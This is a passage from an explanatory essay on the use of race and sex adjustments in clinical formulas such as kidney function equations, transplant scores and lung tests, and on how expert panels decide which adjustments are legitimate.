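The simplest change was to delete the multiplier and treat everyone as the equation had treated non-Black patients. According to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*, this would have given about 981,000 more Black adults a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, raising the share diagnosed from 5.8 to 10.4 percent. Some would have been treated earlier, but others would have been diagnosed despite having healthy kidneys. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) includes a Californian study of people who had offered to donate a kidney. Without the multiplier, the old equation underestimated the Black volunteers' kidney function by about 12 points, which could wrongly rule out a healthy donor. Only 37 of the volunteers were Black, so the true error could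 be much smaller or larger.

The alternative was to fit a new equation to the data without using race. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a joint task force of the two main American kidney organisations chose this option in 2021 and recommended it to every US laboratory. Compared with the 2009 equation, the new one gives Black patients lower estimates and everyone else higher ones.

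In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Paul Williams (2023) objects that this will remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from a projected 5.51 million non-Black adults. He argues that the old equation was fair because it gave the same recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured kidney function. That standard is sensible, but the old equation did not meet it for the patients close to the transplant threshold whom Zelnick and colleagues studied.

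Evidence from England suggests that many of the 5.51 million reclassified people had incorrect diagnoses before, which makes their reclassification less of a concern. Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, tested both equations on 1,167 adults with moderate kidney disease, 87 percent of them white. The 2009 equation underestimated their kidney function by 2.5 points on average, while the new equation's average error was zero. However, the new equation's errors varied slightly more. Its estimates were within 30 percent of the measured value for 88.0 percent of patients, compared with 90.2 percent for the old equation.

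Doctors reduce or withhold some medicines when the kidneys are weak, so a lower estimate can also lead to a Black patient getting a smaller dose or no drug at all. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* examined diabetes drugs in 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones, and found that the new equation made very little difference to doses or eligibility. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a group of pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates in all decisions about medication.

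### Giving back the lost time

In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national transplant rules, stopped hospitals from using race-adjusted estimates of kidney function for the waiting list. This did not correct the waiting times of Black patients who had already joined the list late. A second rule, effective 5 January 2023, requires hospitals to search old records for Black patients who would have qualified sooner without the adjustment and to backdate their waiting time (OPTN, *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*).

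More than 21,000 Black patients had gained waiting-time credit by June 2025, according to a study of all US kidney transplants since January 2022 reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). The median gain was 1.7 years, close to the delay Zelnick and colleagues had estimated. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the change and then levelled off. Of the patients who gained time, 7,484 received a kidney during the study.

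The transplant rate for other patients did not change significantly. That is encouraging, but some of them may still have lost out, because moving thousands of people up a queue for scarce kidneys must move others down. The overall transplant rate was rising at the time, which could have hidden a modest loss for the others.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any extra waiting time. Missing laboratory results may explain why. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 104 of the 274 patients eligible for a correction at one hospital lacked the results they needed to prove their case. Other patients across the country learned that they had kidney disease only when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to correct. The correction therefore does least for people who had the least medical care. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased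 Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* quotes Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, who thinks the correction has given patients what they were owed and that the remaining problem is getting patients onto the waiting list at all.

The correction also uses race. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, explains that a hospital must first confirm that a candidate is on the list as Black or African American, and that candidates of other races cannot qualify. The old equation used race to guess at a patient's muscle mass, while the correction uses it to identify the people whose results the laboratories had inflated, a purpose for which it is nearly exact. It can still miss a patient of mixed ancestry whom a laboratory recorded as Black and a transplant hospital later recorded as white.

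### The race of the donor

American transplant rules also used race to grade donated kidneys. The Kidney Donor Profile Index scores each kidney from 0 to 100 by how soon it is likely to fail, where lower is better. Until October 2024, a kidney got a worse score if the donor was Black. OPTN then removed race from the index, along with hepatitis C infection, which doctors can now cure.

*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compared the year before the change with the year after. The number of Black donors' kidneys in the best category rose from 300 to 711, and the number in the worst fell from 1,519 to 770. The next table shows the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted.

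| Index score | Black donors, before | Black donors, after | Other donors, before | Other donors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 98.7% | 95.6% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| 21 to 34 | 93.3% | 91.8% | 92.7% | 95.3% |
| 35 to 85 | 78.9% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 76.6% |
| 86 to 100 | 37.0% | 34.4% | 27.4% | 33.3% |
| All | 66.9% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 72.1% |

Surgeons used more of the Black donors' kidneys overall but a smaller share in every category, which is Simpson's paradox again. He and colleagues suspect that some surgeons still rate a kidney lower when the donor is Black. The drop within each category is weak evidence for this, because the categories no longer contain the same kidneys. A kidney that moved from the worst category to the next one up was probably better than those that stayed and worse than those already in the higher category, so its move would lower the share used in both categories.

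Comparing Black donors' kidneys with others in the same category is more informative. Before the change, surgeons accepted Black donors' kidneys more often, as they would if they thought the index was too harsh. Afterwards, they accepted them slightly less often in three of the four categories. Either some surgeons kept their old suspicions, or the penalty was too large but had some basis. Data on how long the regraded kidneys last would help settle this, but one year is too short to collect them. The removal of hepatitis C from the index and a federal crackdown on kidneys that bypassed the official queue may also have affected the figures.

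### Lungs: one test, several decisions

Kidney function was a relatively easy case because the multiplier mostly harmed the people it applied to and researchers could check it against a direct measurement. Lung function is a harder case. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and its software compares the result with the amount expected for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. For decades, the software also used a lower expected amount for Black people, so the same result looked closer to normal for a Black patient.

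Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) trace the modern adjustment to a 1974 study of asbestos workers in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*. The study reported a 13 percent difference in lung function between Black and white men but took little account of their living conditions. The clinic in the city with the mouldy flats would make a similar mistake if it set the normal lung function for Riverside by testing Riverside tenants. The average would already include the damage from the mould, so the clinic could mistake a tenant with scarred lungs for a healthy one.

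In 2023 the American and European societies of lung specialists endorsed equations that average across racial groups. Horsfall and colleagues collect projections of the effects, which differ from one decision to the next:

- **Lung transplants.** Waits would shorten by 4.3 days for Black and Asian candidates and lengthen by 1.1 days for white and Hispanic ones.
- **Compensation for lung damage.** Eligibility for payments would double among Black adults and fall by a quarter among white adults.
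- **Firefighting and similar jobs.** More Black applicants and fewer white applicants would fail the lung test.
- **Lung cancer surgery.** When researchers gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, the share of Black patients whom they would refer for an operation fell from 79 to 53 percent.

The change lowers Black patients' lung function scores, which helps them when a low score brings benefits and hurts them when it disqualifies them from something. The last figure is the most worrying, since surgery may be a patient's best chance of a cure. But surgeons hesitate to operate on patients with low scores because they have to leave enough lung for the patient to breathe with. If the old equations overestimated Black patients' lung function, some of those operations were more dangerous than the surgeons believed. If the new ones underestimate it, patients will miss operations they could have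 survived. Researchers could find out which is true from records of how patients fared after surgery, but not from answers to hypothetical cases.

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call a prediction "polar" if one end of the scale is always better for the person, as a high place on a transplant list is. The patient then wants a favourable score, while the people running the list want an accurate one, and patients compete with one another. In a non-polar decision, such as whether an operation is worth its risks, patient and doctor both want the most accurate prediction. Paulus and Kent argue that including race in non-polar predictions can improve decisions for every group if it adds information the other variables lack. They are far more wary of using race to ration care.

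A spirometer reading can inform decisions about both surgery and compensation. By that reasoning, a surgeon might properly use whichever equation best predicts survival after an operation, even if it included race, while a compensation board used one that did not. Using two equations would be awkward, and a patient might fairly wonder why the same lungs were judged healthy enough for surgery but damaged enough for a pension. The measured volume of air would be the same, but the surgeon and the board would be using it to answer different questions.

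### The case for keeping race

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties have moved away from race-based tools. Some researchers think the movement could harm the patients it is meant to help. Their best evidence comes from diseases where outcomes differ between groups and a formula's other variables do not explain the difference.

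Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 Californians who had undergone surgery for bowel cancer. They built two models to predict recurrence, one without race and one with it, and assumed that doctors would closely follow up anyone whose predicted risk was above 5 percent. "Net benefit" in the table is a score that rises with each recurrence caught and falls slightly with each false alarm. A perfect model would score 100.

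| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False alarms, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, without race | 62.7 | 72.5 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
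| Net benefit, with race | 60.4 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 67.5 |

Without race, the model missed about three times as many recurrences among minority patients as among white patients. It was also poorly calibrated for Black patients, underestimating risk for high-risk patients and overestimating it for low-risk patients. Adding race largely corrected the calibration and reduced the misses in all three minority groups. Khor and colleagues conclude that leaving race out could lead to worse care for these patients.

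The study's table makes the case for including race look weaker. The model with race caught more recurrences among minority patients mainly by rating more of them as high-risk, so false alarms rose too. Adding race slightly lowered the net benefit for Black patients. For Hispanic patients, following up everybody would have scored 67.5, better than either model. The groups were also small. With 554 Black patients, the true share of recurrences missed by the model without race could plausibly be between 2 and 16 percent.

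*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with a diabetes risk score from the Framingham Offspring Study, whose participants were mostly white. When researchers applied the score to other Americans, it overestimated the risk of type 2 diabetes for white people and underestimated it for Black people. A clinic that used the score to choose whom to screen would have missed Black patients who needed a test. The paper also cites research finding that breast cancer screening would have to start ten years earlier for Black women than for white women to detect cancers at a similar rate.

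Using race in a formula can also compensate for poor records. Obra and colleagues point out that family history, which many cancer tools use, is often incomplete for recent immigrants and for anyone whose relatives had little medical care. A blank entry then means different things in different groups. Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, 250 of every 1,000 people have a relative with bowel cancer. Those 250 have a 20 percent risk of developing it themselves, and everyone else has a 4 percent risk. Doctors record all 250 histories in group A but only 100 in group B.

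In group A, the 750 people with no recorded family history have a risk of 4 percent. In group B, 900 people have no recorded family history, but 150 of them have an affected relative, so the average risk is (150 × 20% + 750 × 4%) ÷ 900, or 6.7 percent. A model that ignores group membership gives everyone with no recorded history the same risk, about 5.5 percent. If a clinic uses this model and screens people above 6 percent, it will turn away all 900 in group B, 60 of whom will develop cancer. If the model included group membership, the clinic would invite them. The two groups are biologically the same in this example, and the group label corrects for the family histories that doctors failed to record.

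### What race stands in for

Better questions about family history would solve that problem without a race term. They would identify the 150 people at high risk, so there would be no need to invite all 900. Critics make the same point about most race adjustments. Race stands in for unmeasured factors, such as delayed diagnosis, pollution or the quality of the local hospital, and does not itself cause a cancer to return.

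A proxy of this kind can do harm when patients are offered less because a formula predicts a worse outcome for them. The calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean predicted a lower chance of success for Black and Hispanic women. Chakradeo and colleagues attribute the difference to factors such as income and insurance, and report that the calculator's use steered these women towards further surgery, which has greater risks and a slower recovery. Its developers removed race in 2021. In the bowel cancer model, by contrast, patients with a higher predicted risk get more care. In Hellman's terms, the calculator compounded an injustice if poverty had made earlier births more dangerous, whereas extra scans for cancer patients would not.

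This favours keeping race in some models for now, but the label is crude. Staff in the 1999 kidney study assigned it by skin colour and counted the Hispanic and Asian participants as white. The 2009 equation was based on data from several countries, without any check on whether "Black" meant the same thing in France as in the United States. A man with one Black parent and one white parent received either the whole multiplier or none of it. A term that improves the average prediction for a group can therefore still be badly wrong for many people in it.

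Measuring the missing cause directly would be better, and for kidneys that is partly possible. Cystatin C, another substance that kidneys clear from the blood, depends less on muscle than creatinine does. When Yan and colleagues pooled the available studies, equations that used cystatin C alone were wrong by an average of half a point for Black participants and almost nothing for others. In the English study, equations that used both substances, with or without race, came within 30 percent of the measured value for 94.9 percent of patients. In that mostly white sample, adding cystatin C improved accuracy more than removing race had reduced it. The study had only 60 Black patients, too few to show which equation works best for them.

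The cystatin C test also costs about £3.80 in England, compared with 43 pence for creatinine, and its results depend heavily on how the laboratory calibrates its machine. The equation that used cystatin C alone was within 30 percent of the true value for 72.5 percent of patients before Lamb and colleagues corrected for calibration, and for 89.5 percent afterwards.

A more accurate test also doesn't always make access more equal. In the American data of Zelnick and colleagues, an equation based on cystatin C would have brought 448 Black patients below the threshold of 20, about the same as the 462 under the race-adjusted equation and far fewer than the 589 without the multiplier. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* describes similar findings by Elaine Ku. Under the new race-free equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin C, racial differences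 remained in how much waiting time patients could build up before dialysis. The equation that uses only creatinine seemed likely to reduce those differences more.

One possible reason is that kidney disease progresses faster in Black patients, so they have less time before their kidneys fail than white patients with the same kidney function. Ku's earlier work suggested letting Black patients join the transplant waiting list at a slightly higher level of kidney function than white patients. This would be a new race adjustment in the opposite direction from the old one. It would be more defensible because it would respond to an urgent need instead of discounting it, but it would still use race as a proxy for the speed of the disease, which repeated blood tests can measure in each patient.

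### Why sex terms cause less argument

The 2021 kidney equation dropped race but kept sex. At the same age and creatinine level, a woman gets a lower estimate of kidney function than a man because women have less muscle on average and so release less creatinine. The same kind of argument once supported the race multiplier, yet hardly anyone campaigned against the use of sex.

The score that ranks American patients for a liver transplant now includes a sex term. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, uses blood tests to estimate how soon a patient is likely to die without a transplant, and patients with higher scores go first. One of the tests is creatinine, because failing kidneys make liver disease more dangerous. A woman with the same creatinine level as a man tends to have weaker kidneys, so the old score understated her illness, and women were more likely than men with the same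 score to die waiting. The current version, MELD 3.0, has given women an extra 1.33 points since 2023. For a woman with a normal level of albumin, a blood protein, the extra points have about the same effect as a 13 percent increase in creatinine.

The sex correction is about as large as the 1.159 multiplier for Black patients, and both concern muscle and creatinine, but the evidence for the sex correction is stronger. Men have more muscle than women on average in every population, and sex hormones explain much of the difference. The claim that Black people have more muscle came from weak studies, and the multiplier didn't work when doctors used it in Africa. Researchers are also less likely to mistake the effects of poverty or pollution for a natural difference when they adjust for sex than when they adjust for race.

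The adjustments also differ in whom they help. The extra points move women up the liver list, and the sex term in the kidney equation lets a woman qualify for a transplant at a lower creatinine level than a man. The race multiplier made an already disadvantaged group wait longer. If the sex terms had delayed women's transplants, they would surely have met more resistance. It is reasonable to care whom an adjustment helps when a score is used to ration organs, although this can make people less curious about whether the adjustment is accurate.

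Some sex terms deserve the same scrutiny. Mohottige and colleagues describe a 1976 kidney equation that doctors still use to set doses of cancer drugs. It multiplies a woman's result by 0.85, but its developers had studied 249 men and no women, and took the figure from earlier work. The evidence for that figure is hardly better than the evidence for the race multiplier. Obra and colleagues were able to compare the numbers of male and female participants for 374 tools, and men outnumbered women for 242 of them.

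Sex is also a proxy for muscle mass and, like race, can lead to wrong estimates for individuals. A frail man with little muscle releases little creatinine, so the kidney equation overestimates his kidney function, and on the liver list he gets no extra points to make up for his low creatinine. Hormone treatment changes the muscle mass of transgender patients, so neither option on the form may suit them.

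A term for sex can also reflect past mistreatment. If doctors have long overlooked heart disease in women, the term will make the missed diagnoses look like a biological difference between men and women. SCORE2, a European heart-risk calculator, uses separate formulas for men and women, but Chakradeo and colleagues cite studies in which its accuracy still differed between the sexes.

The liver score's correction is much easier to defend than these, because it compensates for a known fault in a blood test, and women had been dying because of that fault. The correction could still become unnecessary. If hospitals measured cystatin C in everyone on the liver list, researchers could check whether the 1.33 points still improved the prediction of who would die, and whether the frail men needed some of those points more.

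## How do experts decide which influences are legitimate?

In medicine, a committee usually decides when the case for including race or sex in a formula is good enough. Panels that write clinical guidelines have long made such choices about tests and treatments, and since 2020 several other groups have drawn up rules for using race in medical formulas. They differ in whom they include, how they reach agreement and how far they separate medical findings from moral judgements.

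### Inside a guideline panel

A guideline panel starts with a narrow question, such as whether a drug does more good than harm in adults with early kidney disease. Reviewers gather the relevant studies and rate how much the panel can trust the combined result. Many panels use a system called GRADE, which has four levels of certainty, from high to very low. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies usually start at low. The reviewers lower the rating if, for example, the studies were badly run, contradict one another or enrolled patients unlike those the guideline is for. Finally, the panel weighs the benefits against harms, costs and patients' preferences, and issues a strong or a conditional recommendation.

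Some official-looking advice is written without these steps. In a discussion reported by TechTarget, Shazia Siddique of the University of Pennsylvania distinguished guidelines from "guidance documents", which may contain the opinion of only one or two experts.

A medical guideline can recommend a treatment by group even when the treatment works equally well for everyone. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 15 of every 1,000 patients. In group A, 40 of every 1,000 people would otherwise have a heart attack, so the drug prevents 10 and does more harm than good. In group B, 80 would, so the drug prevents 20 and is worth taking. The guideline panel could recommend the drug only to group B, or to anyone whose own heart attack risk is above 6 percent, where benefit and harm balance. Using individual risk seems better, but it may only move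 the dispute about group labels from the guideline to the risk calculator.

*Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues) notes that international guidelines recommended reporting kidney function with the 2009 equation or a similarly accurate one. A laboratory that followed this advice adopted the equation's race multiplier too. But most American laboratories were still using the 1999 equation, which had a larger multiplier.

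In other cases, the panel itself chose to include race. The American Academy of Pediatrics used to advise doctors that a feverish child was less likely to have a urinary tract infection if the child was Black. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) reports that this guidance delayed treatment for Black children and that much of the evidence contradicted it. The Academy has since decided to remove race from all its guidelines.

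Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues also point out that clinical trials have historically enrolled too few people from minority groups. If a panel's evidence includes few Black patients, the panel cannot confirm or rule out a difference in how they respond. It must then either give everyone the same recommendation or give none to the group it knows least about.

### Three questions about a race adjustment

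In 2020 Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones proposed a simpler test in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their article, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, asks three questions about any race adjustment:

1. Does robust evidence support it, once researchers have considered bias, confounding and whether the result holds in other populations?
2. Is there a plausible causal mechanism for the racial difference?
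3. Would the adjustment relieve health inequities or make them worse?

The kidney multiplier does badly on all three. It failed in African patients, the muscle mass theory used to justify it rested on weak studies, and it delayed transplants for Black patients.

Looking for a mechanism can also lead to a better variable, as happened with the calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. According to Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, later evidence traced the racial difference to chronic high blood pressure, which is more common among Black and Hispanic women. The revised calculator uses chronic high blood pressure instead of race, so a Black woman without the condition no longer gets a lower estimate just because other Black women have it.

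The test is less helpful when its three answers conflict, because Vyas and colleagues don't say how to weigh them. Adding race to the model for bowel cancer recurrence caught more cases among minority patients, although nobody had established why their cancers returned more often. Someone who insists on a mechanism would reject the race term, while someone who cares most about inequity might keep it. The question about inequity is also partly moral, since extra follow-up brings both earlier treatment and false alarms, and people may disagree about whether a group that gets more of both is better off.

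### The kidney task force

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced their joint task force on race and kidney function in July 2020. Its 14 unpaid members included kidney specialists, patients, a laboratory scientist, a pharmacist and an expert in public health surveillance. At the first meeting, members told one another which way they were leaning. They agreed to keep their discussions confidential so that people could speak candidly. As a result, outsiders could not see who had argued for what.

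Over ten months they heard from specialists in kidney measurement, genetics, racism and laboratory standards. They also held public forums for trainees, for health professionals and scientists, and for patients and families. They listed 26 ways to estimate kidney function, 12 of which started from equations with a race term. The next table shows the results of applying some of the 26 to the two men of the same age and creatinine level whose unadjusted estimate was 18, assuming that the blended multiplier is a simple weighted average.

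| Approach | White man | Black man |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the multiplier | 18 | 20.9 |
| Report both figures, labelled "low" and "high" muscle mass | 18 and 20.9 | 18 and 20.9 |
| Drop the multiplier | 18 | 18 |
| Apply the multiplier to everyone | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Blend the multiplier, in a clinic where half the patients are Black | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Fit a new equation without race | Between 18 and 20.9 | Same as the white man |

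Some of these approaches remove race from the laboratory report without solving the problem. If a laboratory gives two figures labelled by muscle mass, the doctor still has to choose one, and may choose by race. With a blended multiplier, a man's result could change if he moved to a hospital with a different racial mix.

The task force narrowed the list to five approaches and compared them on six criteria. According to Mohottige and colleagues, the criteria were the availability and standardisation of the test, ease of implementation, the diversity of the people studied, accuracy against measured kidney function, the consequences for care and research, and how well the approach served patients. Karen Titus reports in *CAP Today* that the task force chose the new creatinine equation because it left race out, used data from a diverse population, was immediately available to every laboratory,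 was acceptably accurate, and had no consequences that fell disproportionately on one group. The task force also called for wider use of cystatin C, which was harder for many laboratories to adopt immediately.

In their interim report, Delgado and colleagues were unusually open about their reasoning, marking each statement in a list of 30 items as evidence (E) or value (V). One statement they marked as evidence is that Black Americans have more creatinine in their blood than white Americans with the same measured kidney function. They marked it as a value that equations should not be less accurate for one age group, sex or race than for another.

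Some of the labels are unconvincing. A prediction that cystatin C tests could become cheaper with wider use is marked as a value, although it could be checked against later prices. More importantly, according to one evidence statement, the existing equations were equally accurate for Black and non-Black outpatients. Together with the value statement about equal accuracy, this seems to favour keeping those equations. The new equation moved the two groups' estimates in opposite directions, so if the average errors were equal before, they cannot be equal now.

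The errors that Zelnick and colleagues found near the transplant threshold weaken the case for the old equation, but the task force clearly considered more than accuracy. Its co-chair, Cynthia Delgado, said in the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* that its approach "balanced social justice with scientific rigor". Giving up a little accuracy for an equation that no longer sorts patients by race is reasonable, and readers who disagree can at least see what the task force gave up.

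### Who had a stake in the answer?

In March 2021, before the task force had finished, its two sponsoring organisations declared that equations for kidney function should not include race modifiers, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *Removing Race from Estimates of Kidney Function* (2021). The task force's interim report, published the following month, still listed race-based options. The task force could have recommended one of them, but only by contradicting the organisations that had appointed it.

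Several members disclosed consulting work, research funding or other ties with companies, including Bayer and the dialysis provider Fresenius. These ties seem unlikely to favour one equation over another. Professional interests seem more relevant. Lesley Inker moderated the session on how well the equations perform and was also the lead author of the equation that the task force recommended. Few people know the subject well enough to develop such an equation, so excluding them all would leave a panel with little expertise. The task force had a different expert moderate each subject to keep any one member from dominating. A stronger safeguard would be to have developers present their equations and then leave the room for the vote.

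Another weakness is that revision can be slow. In Healio's *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; ‘more work ahead’* (2021), Delgado says the race term was first reported 22 years earlier. The change came quickly once students, trainees and other campaigners had pressed for it. A regular review schedule would make the timing depend less on whether people campaign to change a formula.

### Shared decisions and rationing

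Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, considered the wider question of when any medical prediction model should use race, and their panel reached a less uniform answer. Fourteen experts in medicine, statistics, computing, ethics, law and related fields met online five times between November 2020 and November 2021. They voted anonymously on a five-point scale, saw the results at once, discussed them and voted again on revised wording. A statement passed if at least 75 percent of those voting agreed with it, so if all 14 voted, it could pass with three dissenting. The panel ended with 31 items.

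The experts built on Paulus and Kent's distinction between polar and non-polar predictions. In shared decisions, the main non-polar case, doctor and patient choose together, for instance whether a man should have a prostate biopsy. GUIDE allows race in a model for these decisions only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It adds information that other obtainable variables do not provide.
- Its effect is statistically robust.
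- Its effect is large enough to change the decision for some patients.

When a model is used to ration a resource, GUIDE recommends that the decision whether to include race be based mainly on the goal of reducing disparities, and that developers check how the model would distribute the resource among racial groups. When principles of fairness conflict, the panel recommends a fair process with public input, openness, a chance to revise the rules and a right of appeal.

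Ladin and colleagues illustrate the case for including race with a model of diabetes risk built on data from 1.1 million Americans with prediabetes. Black patients were about 35 percent more likely than white patients to develop diabetes, and a model without race underestimated their risk. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients at highest predicted risk, Black patients would make up 31 percent of that group if the model excluded race and 51 percent if it included race. Using the model without race, the health system would offer places to some white patients ahead of Black patients at higher risk.

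The panel also set out objections to using race: it conflicts with the principle that people should not be classified by race, may encourage the belief that races are biologically distinct, and could make patients trust their doctors less, although the panel knew of no direct evidence for the loss of trust. Ladin and colleagues acknowledge later work showing that even where race improves accuracy, it may bring only modest benefits in shared decisions, so a model without it may often be preferable.

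Unlike the test of Vyas and colleagues, GUIDE does not require a plausible causal mechanism, because a prediction needs only a stable correlation. A barometer, for example, predicts storms without causing them. But knowing the mechanism helps in judging whether a correlation will last. The kidney multiplier was stable enough in the American data but failed abroad, and a better account of what it stood for might have helped people anticipate this. A sensible compromise would be to accept an unexplained correlation for patients like those in the data and to test it again before using it elsewhere.

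The rule for rationing is also one-sided, because it would count against a term that accurately moved Black patients down a transplant list but could support one that moved them up. People who think past injustice creates a special claim will welcome that. Others will say that a patient's place in a queue should not depend on how disadvantaged their group is on average.

Some predictions also serve both purposes. An estimate of kidney function, for example, guides both drug doses and access to the transplant list. The task force wanted every laboratory to use the same standard estimate, so it could not adopt a separate equation for each purpose. The GUIDE panel accepts that the distinction is not always clear, and that a shared decision can turn into rationing when supplies run short.

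### A checklist for existing models

Guidance for developers does not tell a hospital whether a model it already uses is sound. Siddique, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, offer a checklist of ten questions, CARE-CPM, to add to an established tool for finding bias in prediction models. It applies whether or not a model includes race. Reviewers ask, among other things:

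- whether the people in the data resemble the patients on whom doctors will use the model;
- whether the developers explained why they included race;
- whether missing data or loss of contact with patients differed between groups;
- whether the predicted outcome is a poor stand-in for the real one, as healthcare costs are for need;
- whether each group had enough cases to test the model separately.

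The researchers tried the checklist on a widely used set of American equations for heart disease risk. The equations had already scored as high risk of bias on the established tool, and that rating did not change. But the researchers used the extra questions to identify specific problems. The data contained relatively few heart attacks and strokes among Black participants, the developers had excluded people with missing information, and there were no separate equations for Hispanic, Asian or Native American patients.

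The checklist rests on a limited consensus. The researchers sent a survey to 21 experts, and nine replied, one of whom identified as an expert in health equity. A steering group of 14 also helped write the questions. An item needed an average score above 7 out of 10, yet the item on differences in life expectancy scored exactly 7 in the published figures. Respondents agreed more about collecting good data than about when race should be taken into account. The item on whether developers had collected data on race in a consistent way scored 9.25, while the item on whether they had avoided using race as a proxy for something they could measure better scored 7.5, with the widest spread of opinion.

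The checklist also covers whether the reason for including race is transparent, but it has no standard for judging whether the reason is good. It can help a hospital find hidden choices, but the hospital would still need something like GUIDE, or its own ethics committee, to judge them.

### Whose judgement should count?

Doctors and statisticians wrote most of these rules, and patients often do not know that the formulas exist. In 2021 a US health agency asked for comments on the use of race in healthcare algorithms and emailed about 170,000 professionals and organisations. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (Jain, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 42 responses, only five of which came from individuals. Respondents disagreed about whether algorithms should include race or social factors such as housing and income. One respondent had interviewed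 women about a calculator used in their care, and most of the women learned only then that it included race. The GUIDE panel recommends telling patients when a model uses their race.

In a British study, *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, Clark, Leech and colleagues (2012) showed 908 kidney patients and 113 health workers pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should get a kidney. The two differed in waiting time, tissue match, age, number of dependants and other illnesses. From the answers, the researchers estimated how many extra years of waiting each advantage was worth. The table shows these estimates, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

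| Advantage | Patients outside ethnic minorities | Ethnic minority patients | Health workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable tissue match instead of a non-favourable one | 4.6 (3.6 to 5.7) | 0.5 (−2.5 to 3.5) | 3.8 (0.7 to 6.9) |
| One more dependant | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.6) | 2.4 (1.4 to 3.4) | 1.6 (0.7 to 2.4) |
| Being ten years younger | 1.6 (1.2 to 2.0) | 1.5 (0.3 to 2.7) | 4.8 (3.1 to 6.6) |
| Moderate instead of severe life-shortening illness | 15.9 (13.9 to 17.9) | 10.3 (5.0 to 15.5) | 19.4 (12.7 to 26.1) |

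Patients who were not from ethnic minorities would give a kidney to a well-matched patient over a poorly matched one who had waited up to 4.6 years longer. Health workers gave matching a similar weight. Among ethnic minority patients, the effect of matching was small and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

All the respondents had the same information about the benefit: 89 percent of kidneys with a favourable match survive the first year, compared with 86 percent with a non-favourable one. So they disagreed mainly about how much three percentage points should count. Clark and colleagues suggest that minority patients value matching less because they are less likely to get a good match. Self-interest may partly explain this, but it could equally explain why other patients value matching so highly.

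The results for minorities are fairly uncertain. The minority group had only 96 people. Half were Asian and 27 were from white minorities such as the Irish, so the results are limited evidence about Black patients. Most respondents had answered a leaflet in a kidney charity's newsletter, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

Participants in the pilot study judged more directly which factors are fair. The pilot originally listed employment status, but some participants objected that this would discriminate against retired people and those too ill to work. The researchers dropped it after asking everyone in the pilot and finding that most wanted it removed and that it had no significant effect on their choices. Participants also thought it mattered whether patients had caused their own illness and whether they followed medical advice. The researchers left these factors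 out after doctors advised them that alcohol and drugs rarely cause kidney failure, and that patients unlikely to follow treatment would not get a transplant.

Survey experiments outside medicine suggest how people make such judgements. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 576 people about information that software might use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Participants rated each kind of information on eight properties, including its relevance, its reliability and whether a person can control it. These ratings predicted with over 85 percent accuracy whether a participant would judge it fair to use the information. Participants still disagreed considerably about particular kinds of information, perhaps partly because they held different beliefs about the facts, such as whether a friend's criminal record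 predicts a person's own behaviour. Better evidence could reduce disagreement about such facts, but not moral disagreement about whether a person should be treated worse because of a friend's crimes.

### Separating findings from values

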